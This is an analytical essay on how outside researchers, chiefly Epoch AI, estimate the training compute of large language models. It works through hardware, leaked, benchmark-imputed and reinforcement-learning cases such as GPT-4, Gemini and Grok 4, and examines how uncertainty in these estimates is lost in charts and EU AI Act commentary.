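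Suppose DeepSeek had disclosed only its chips and the length of the run. An outsider using the BF16 peak and the usual 30% to 50% utilisation would have estimated 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that contains the right answer. Someone who had heard about FP8 and used the FP8 peak with the same utilisation would have got 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even the low end of that range is too high. The usual utilisation range comes mainly from 16-bit training, and Zhao and colleagues say that no large open-source model had been trained in FP8 before DeepSeek-V3. For an 8-bit run, an estimator should either start from the 16-bit peak or assume much lower utilisation of the 8-bit peak.

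### GPT-4

The figures for GPT-4 come from a single report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis published for paying subscribers in July 2023. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources", but OpenAI has never confirmed it. The details soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin (The Decoder, 2023), and Thompson (2023), who tracks AI models on his website, reproduces the leaked text.

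According to the leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, with utilisation of 32% to 36%. An A100's peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. The middle of each range gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 s × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The leaked text has its own total, 2.15 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The leak also covers the model's size and data. It describes 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token, and about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. That makes about 280 billion active parameters out of 1.8 trillion. The model trained on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats, so counting operations gives

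6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two results are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both use numbers from one leak. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and 6.1 × 10²⁵ in 90. Dividing the total calculated from parameters and tokens by these figures gives 32% and 36%, exactly the range in the leak, so someone probably calculated the utilisation this way rather than measuring it. If so, the hardware calculation reverses the division and returns the same total even if the parameter and token counts are wrong.

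Replacing the leaked utilisation with the usual 30% to 50% gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Apart from that assumed utilisation, this range depends only on the number of chips and the days of training, so it better reflects what the hardware evidence supports.

The parameter count is also uncertain. A few weeks before the SemiAnalysis report, the programmer George Hotz described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each. That comes to 1.76 trillion, close to the leaked total, and The Decoder treated the SemiAnalysis report as confirming most of what Hotz had said. But compute depends on how many parameters are active for each token, so the two accounts could still imply quite different amounts. If two of Hotz's eight models processed each token, the active parameters would number 440 billion and the compute would be 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

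Thompson's summary lists 16 trillion tokens, which would give 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the leaked 280 billion active parameters. The leaked text also mentions a later stage that used about 2 trillion tokens to teach the model to process images, and counting those could raise the estimate by up to 15%. These changes are small next to the factor of thirty that Epoch AI's "Speculative" grade allows. If the leak is broadly accurate, GPT-4's compute is probably known to within a factor of two or three.

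### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google disclosed even less about Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. *Gemini* says Google trained the model on "a large fleet" of TPUv4s across several data centres. The TPUv4 is one of Google's own AI chips, which it installs in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods. The report gives neither the number of chips nor the length of the run.

Two chip counts circulated. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had amassed 77,000 TPUv4s for its Gemini work. SemiAnalysis was the source for a suggestion that Ultra could have used 14 SuperPods, which would be 57,344 chips. The peak speed is public: Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, a presentation by two Google engineers, list 275 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. At 40% utilisation, a 30-day month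 on the smaller number of chips comes to

57,344 × 2.59 × 10⁶ s × 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and a month on 77,000 chips comes to 2.2 × 10²⁵.

| Length of run | 57,344 chips | 77,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 months | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 months | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 months | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Nearly all the published estimates fall within the range of this table. Three months on the smaller number of chips gives about 5 × 10²⁵, and four months on the larger number gives about 9 × 10²⁵. A SemiAnalysis chart from June 2024 put the model at about 7 × 10²⁵. No one outside Google knew how long the run took, and this affected the estimates more than the disagreement over chips did.

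Epoch AI lists 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini, a figure that combines a hardware estimate with one from benchmark scores. Its earlier estimate was 9 × 10²⁵, according to the February 2024 background notes to a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The notes in the notebook behind the lower figure give a run of three to six months, but the code allowed one to six months and produced a hardware estimate of 6 × 10²⁵. With three to six months in the code, the same calculation gives 10²⁶. Changing the assumed minimum length of the run is therefore enough to produce most of the difference between the old and new estimates, without any new fact about Gemini. The notebook also assumed utilisation of 40% to 60%, which is high for a run spread over several data centres.

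A forecast from before the release was higher still. In August, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by the end of the year. Google announced Ultra in December, and Epoch AI currently estimates that training it took a little over twice as much compute as GPT-4. The forecast was about the pace of Google's training in general, so it may have been right about what Google could do and still be a poor guide to how much compute Ultra used.

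### How large a run could be

Even when nothing has leaked about a run, its developer can't have used more chips than it could get, or trained for longer than the time available. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound.

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer who wants to finish by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and better methods. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve about threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35 times a year. Together these make a dollar of training about 4.05 times as effective with each year of waiting. For a run of T years that ends on a fixed date, the benefit is then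 proportional to

T / 4.05^T.

This is largest when T is 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months), the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. On current trends, leading runs would reach that length around May 2027.

Nine months is a soft limit, however. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year achieves about 94% of the maximum benefit, so a developer with some other reason to train for longer would lose little. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the longest sensible run is 6 to 14 months.

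To estimate the number of chips, one can start with the largest data centre. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, which amounts to about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision. A nine-month run there could reach 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the highest estimate for any model so far. Lee expected Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, to have more than twice Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes it as the world's largest in November 2026. For companies with access to sites like these, the upper bound is now too high to be much use in estimating the compute behind any particular model.

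A ceiling based on a site's capacity is more useful for developers with less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has twice the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, the Horinger site could deliver roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, or 6 × 10²⁶ in nine months. A claim that someone had trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model there in half a year would be hard to believe. But the ceiling only applies if the whole run took place at one site, and Google had already combined several data centres to train Gemini Ultra in 2023.

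The opposite mistake is to assume that a company used all its chips for one model. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and they may train several models at once. The 77,000 TPUv4s in The Information's report were for the whole Gemini effort, which included smaller models, so the number is better read as a maximum for Ultra.

DeepSeek is the clearest example, because the number of chips it used for training is public. SemiAnalysis believes the company had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. It shared them with High-Flyer, an affiliated investment fund, and the two used them for trading and research as well as for training and running models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, so an estimate that assumed all 50,000 ran for 54 days would have used about 24 times the actual number. An estimate based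 on the cluster's design would also have been too high. Its network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept DeepSeek to just over two thousand.

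## Inferring compute from benchmark scores: Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis described it as a mid-size mixture of experts that performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra "while using less compute". They didn't give the total or active parameter count, the number of training tokens, or how many chips Google had used and for how long. Epoch AI's record of the model adds only the type of chip, the TPUv4.

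With so little information, the methods described so far can only rule out extreme values. If training took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then by the 6ND rule the model could have had 100 billion active parameters and been trained on 27 trillion tokens, or 300 billion and 9 trillion. At 40% utilisation, the run would have needed about 1.7 million chip-days, which is 103 days on four of Google's SuperPods or 29 days on fourteen. Google could just as feasibly have used three times as much compute, or a fifth as much.

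The comparison with Ultra gives only a vague upper limit on Gemini 1.5 Pro's training compute. "Less" could mean 10% less or 90% less, and Epoch AI's figure for Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is also uncertain.

### The recorded figure

Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* table estimates Gemini 1.5 Pro's training compute at 1.58 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The only explanation is a note that the figure was "imputed from benchmark scores", meaning inferred from the model's test results. Epoch AI grades the record "Speculative", which means the true value could be anywhere between about 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

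In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI rounds the figure to 1.6 × 10²⁵ and labels it "Low-precision". It uses "Speculative" there mostly for models it gives no number. Someone who sees only the list could therefore overestimate Epoch AI's confidence in the Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate.

### From scores to compute

Benchmark scores generally rise with training compute, so researchers can fit a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then use it to estimate another model's compute from its score.

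Epoch AI begins by collecting scores for models such as Llama 3, Nemotron 4 and Mistral Large. The tests include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers report many of these scores themselves, but this probably adds little error. Most developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, were close to Epoch AI's own results.

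The "known" compute figures for the reference models are themselves estimates. Epoch AI derived Mistral Large's from a reported training cost of about €20 million. For Llama 3 70B, it had two figures, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from counting operations and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from a hardware estimate, and its database gives a value between them.

For each test, Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores and the logarithm of compute. A straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%, while a sigmoid flattens at both ends. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of curve for the share of problems a model solves as its reinforcement learning continues, because it gave more stable fits than the power laws that researchers usually apply to pretraining. One way to write such a curve is

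S = F + (A − F) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

S is the score and C is the training compute. F is the score a model would get by guessing, and A is the ceiling that scores approach as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between the two, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. To get compute from a score, the estimator solves for C:

C = C_mid × ((S − F) / (A − S))^(1/B).

A hypothetical example shows how sensitive this is. Suppose a test has four choices per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the fitted curve has a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B equal to 1.

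| Invented score | Compute read from the curve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 62% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 91% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 93% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Two more points raise the compute estimate by 12% in the middle of the curve but double it near the top. The fit is also least certain near the top. If the true ceiling were 94% instead of 95%, a score of 93% would correspond to 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a score of 94% or more could not be converted into an estimate. Estimates are also unreliable at the bottom of the curve, because a model that barely beats guessing could have used almost any small amount of compute.

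On real tests, the middle of the curve can also be quite flat. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scoring two points higher, which takes about four more correct answers on the 198-question test, therefore raises the compute estimate by almost half.

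Since a single test can give a misleading estimate, Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every test with a score for the model and uses the median. If three tests gave 9 × 10²⁴, 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate would be 1.4 × 10²⁵, no matter how high the largest result was. The median doesn't help if the results are all too high or all too low.

### Efficient models look larger than they are

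The main reason they might all err together is that developers differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. Better data, architecture or training methods can raise a model's scores without more compute. Imputation estimates the compute that the reference models would have needed to reach the same score. If a developer needs only a third of that, the estimate will be three times too high.

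The differences between developers can be large. The table below uses GPQA Diamond scores and compute figures published by Epoch AI. Each row takes one model as the only reference and applies Denain's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute to estimate the compute of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 45%. This method is much cruder than Epoch AI's own calculation, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference.

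| Reference model | Its training compute | Its score | Implied compute for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

The highest result is more than a hundred times the lowest. DeepSeek-V2 came out a year after GPT-4 and scored nine points higher with about a twentieth of the compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, describes a similar spread on HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test on which model families differed more than tenfold in efficiency.

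Epoch AI addresses this for leading models from 2024 by keeping only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, meaning they scored higher for their compute than a curve fitted to Llama 3 alone would predict. In the table, this would probably remove GPT-4 and reduce the spread from more than 100-fold to about 17-fold.

The restriction reduces the bias but can't remove it, because nobody outside Google knows how efficient Gemini 1.5 Pro was. If Gemini 1.5 Pro matched Ultra with less compute, as Google announced, no single curve can give the right compute estimate for both.

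Efficiency also improves over time, so a reference set goes out of date. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the other models whose compute Epoch had imputed, and its true compute was probably lower than its scores would suggest. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

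### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, breaks the link between scores and compute more directly. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. By September 2024, Flash scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, four points more than the first version of Pro, so imputing compute from that test would make Flash look like the larger training run. Epoch AI notes that Flash's compute implicitly includes Pro's, so the right figure for Flash isn't obvious. Counting only Flash's own run would understate the compute needed to produce it, but adding Pro's would give a total that is little guide to the size of that run.

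Training after pretraining (post-training) can also raise scores a lot. A second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in September 2024, scored 58% on GPQA Diamond, up from 45%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 13-point gain would correspond to about twelve times as much compute, or about 6 to 26 times as much allowing for random error in both scores. Google is very unlikely to have used twelve times as much compute on an update to the same model seven months later, so better post-training is a more plausible explanation. The imputed figure therefore depends heavily on which version is used, but Epoch AI's table has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

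The second version also scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* page gives the first version a score of 126, and Epoch AI gives the second 132.

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly, because they include the models' pretraining loss. As Kaplan points out, that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If two models from the same company have the same loss but different scores, the difference must come largely from later training or from how the models work when they answer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists several such cases:

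| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, which suggests a larger or better pretraining run, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Estimating pretraining compute from the scores would therefore put the two models in the wrong order. Reinforcement learning also adds to total training compute, but a curve fitted to models that had little of it can't show how much.

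o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer. They use extra compute each time they answer a question, and this raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Epoch AI therefore doesn't impute training compute for reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before this kind of model became common, so this problem affects its figure less than it would affect a figure for a model released today.

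### How well imputation does on known models

Epoch AI tested its method on models whose compute it already knew. It left one model out, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the missing model's compute from its scores. In a harder version of the test, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | Known compute | Imputed compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
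| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

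The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. This is much smaller than the factor of 30 in the "Speculative" grade. If the same interval held for Gemini 1.5 Pro, its compute would be between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The method may be less accurate than this average suggests, because the average comes from only seven estimates for six models, all with downloadable weights. Epoch AI needs the method for closed models, whose developers may have more efficient unpublished techniques, and the test can't measure that difference.

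The results also bear on whether Gemini 1.5 Pro used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The imputed values closest to its own are 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen2.5 72B and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3 70B, but both models actually used less than 10²⁵. If Gemini 1.5 Pro's imputed value is too high by a factor of only 1.6, the model also falls below the threshold.

The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro seems somewhat more likely to be too high than too low. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and the largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which, like Gemini 1.5 Pro, is a mixture-of-experts model. Such models tend to need less compute for the same score than dense models such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4.

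The estimate could also be too low, for two reasons. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to handle images, audio and video, which takes compute but may do little for its scores on text. Google may also have trained it on more data than would be optimal for its size, as developers often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. This could be why the method underestimated the training compute of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, an unusually large amount for such a small model.

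### Other evidence and circular reasoning

Where it can, Epoch AI combines the scores with other information. It notes that Claude 3 Opus, whose imputed figure is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is known to have used a similar amount of compute to GPT-4. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and wouldn't count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP from the cost and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵. That is almost the same as the 3.6 × 10²⁵ it had imputed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with the two models' nearly equal pretraining loss.

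For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only comparable evidence is Google's statement that it used "less compute" than Ultra. The imputed figure is consistent with this, at about a third of Ultra's. Epoch AI based Ultra's figure partly on hardware and Gemini 1.5 Pro's on benchmark scores, so the ratio could reflect the difference in method rather than a threefold gain in efficiency.

An imputed compute figure can't be used to find out how much of a model's improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. Imputation assumes that the model was about as efficient as the reference models, so using the result to calculate the model's efficiency just returns that assumption.

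The same problem affects studies of how performance rises with compute. An imputed value lies close to the fitted curve because the curve produced it, so including such values makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Epoch AI says these studies should leave them out, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter them out. Epoch's own data comparing compute with GPQA Diamond scores has a blank compute field for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

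People who reuse the database need to take the same step. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with data from the organisation METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It finds that ten times as much compute goes with tasks about five times as long. If any of the compute figures were inferred from benchmark scores, part of that relationship comes from comparing one set of test results with another.

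Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), written by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the results of different tests on one scale without assuming any relationship between training compute and performance. Researchers can then compare the index with compute figures from other sources.

### The search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP

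Epoch AI used imputation most heavily when it searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

To find models from less well-known developers, it searched the results of tests such as MMLU, MATH and GPQA for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models thought to be above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese models, it used two Chinese leaderboards and a lower bar, considering every model that ranked above those trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B. It then estimated each candidate's compute, using imputation if the developer had disclosed too little for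 a better method.

By mid-2025 the search had found 33 models. The compute estimates for seven of them, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are based mainly on benchmark scores, and the estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 are based partly on them. Another eight models have no estimate, but Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough computing power. More than half the list therefore depends to some extent on how well the models perform.

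If the seven imputed figures were all too high by the average factor of 2.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus would drop below 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4 Turbo would be at about 10²⁵. If they were too high by a factor of five, only GPT-4.5 would remain above 10²⁵. Imputed figures can also affect estimates for later models. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 starts from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

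The search also favours efficient models. It could miss a model from a little-known developer that was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but scored badly. A model trained with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that scored well would be a candidate, and its imputed compute might be above the 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch AI keeps a separate group of 22 models that it thinks are below 10²⁵ FLOP but can't confidently rule out.

Image and video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch AI relied on people's preferences between their outputs. Meta's Movie Gen used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produced better videos, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI judged that both models were probably above that threshold, but it didn't estimate a number for either.

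### How the caveats get lost

Epoch AI's charts mark each "Speculative" model with a small question mark to warn readers that the figure isn't precise. This warning is easily lost when others reuse the data. Epoch AI's data also separates compute figures based on benchmarks from those based on hardware, cost or a count of operations, but one Our World in Data chart sorts models into only two groups, "Reported by the developer" and "Estimated by Epoch AI". An estimate imputed from test scores therefore has the same colour as one calculated from published parameter and token counts. An older chart, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026), describes all its figures as estimates from the AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty".

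Articles that cite these estimates can leave out the uncertainty altogether. Giattino and Samborska write in *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months* that Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. They mention no uncertainty, although the grade on Ultra's record implies a range from about 3 million to 3 billion times.

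The omission matters more in legal writing, because the AI Act can impose extra duties on the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)*, a guide on a compliance website, includes "Gemini 1.5 / 2 Pro" among its examples of models with systemic risk. It doesn't mention that the evidence for 1.5 Pro is a set of test scores, or that Epoch AI has no figure for 2 Pro. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a news summary for lawyers, cites Epoch AI as saying that o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 "have already crossed this line". Epoch AI imputed the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and relied partly on test scores for Mistral Large 2. It lists no figure for o1, only a judgement that OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose compute figure is also imputed.

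## What counts as training after pretraining

Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so an estimate that ignored post-training was only about 1% too low. Around September 2024, reasoning models made it worthwhile to use much more reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training this coding model took more compute than pretraining its base model.

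Other practices make the total ambiguous. Developers often train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, and generating it takes compute. If a larger model generated it, as in distillation, training that model may have taken far more compute than training the new one. Developers also continue pretraining older base models, sometimes another company's. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began as Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on data that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning.

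Anyone who gives a single compute figure for such a model has to decide how much of this earlier work to count. Epoch AI includes the base model's pretraining in the total and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

### The arithmetic of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem and each attempt gets a score. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing an attempt takes only forward passes, or about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters, while training on it costs 6N per token, as in pretraining. If a second model with M active parameters does the scoring, it adds about 2M for every token it reads or writes. The total is

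C ≈ 2N × G + 6N × T + 2M × S,

where G is the number of tokens the model generates, T is the number it trains on, and S is the number that the scoring model processes.

A model that trains once on everything it generates therefore uses 8N per token, not counting scoring, which is a third more than in pretraining. G can also be larger than T. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all the attempts in a group get the same score, the scores can't be used to favor one over another. A developer can skip training on that group, but has already used the compute to generate it. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model on each attempt to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one, which adds another 2N per token. Long attempts take even more compute because of attention, which these formulas leave out. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions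 attempts that span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. During pretraining, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can use each weight many times after reading it from memory. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the weights again at every step. Generating many attempts in parallel lets the chip use each reading for more tokens, but some attempts take much longer than others, and chips may also sit idle while a test program or scoring model runs. Cursor and Chen et al. both let generation and training run separately to reduce the waiting.

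In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. The article's appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, so the assumption is unsettled. If generation runs at 5% of peak speed and the training steps at 35%, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 70% of the chip time, and average utilisation is 14%. Applying the pretraining figure of 35% to all the chip-hours would then overestimate compute by a factor of 2.5.

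*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open model, has enough detail for a real example. Pretraining took about 235,000 hours on A100 chips, with average utilisation of 21%:

235,000 × 3,600 s × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Post-training took 4,000 GPU-hours and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so each chip averaged 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 8% of its peak. It used 1.7% as much chip time as pretraining but only 0.65% as many operations. Post-training's share of compute therefore depends on the unit, and companies rarely specify one.

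### Grok 4

xAI made the best-known claim about reinforcement learning at scale. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company wrote that it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It had spent ten times as much compute on this stage as it had for Grok 3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported.

When it launched Grok 4, xAI indicated that the model's pretraining had used as much compute as Grok 3's. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If reinforcement learning at "pretraining scale" means that it used as many operations as pretraining, Grok 4 took about 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If it means equal chip time, and utilisation was three or four times lower during reinforcement learning, the total was about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

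R&D World quotes Elon Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", which implies much more compute, about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2. But Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, in which the chips could have performed only 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP even at full 16-bit speed. Musk may have been counting efficiency gains, since xAI says it made its training six times as compute-efficient, or he may have been speaking loosely.

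Epoch AI's estimate of the chip-hours is also doubtful. At the usual 30% to 50% utilisation, it gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which is less than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3 alone. Epoch AI warns that it had to rely on vague statements from xAI. The evidence supports a total of several times 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, but not a precise split between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

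### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it came out later and was better at tasks such as coding. It roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, and keep post-training spending at $2 million, without losing performance. OpenAI could in theory have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and training data, and its competitors were catching up.

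SemiAnalysis has since reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but if true, it would make GPT-5's training compute easier to compare with GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 would then have matched GPT-4.5 if its additional post-training had used 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70% of GPT-4o's total. That is quite possible, because OpenAI was concentrating on reinforcement learning. However, estimates based on hardware put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5's post-training would have needed 2.7 to 11 times GPT-4o's total to match that. Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore fairly safe if the hardware estimate is right, but much less so if the benchmark estimate is.

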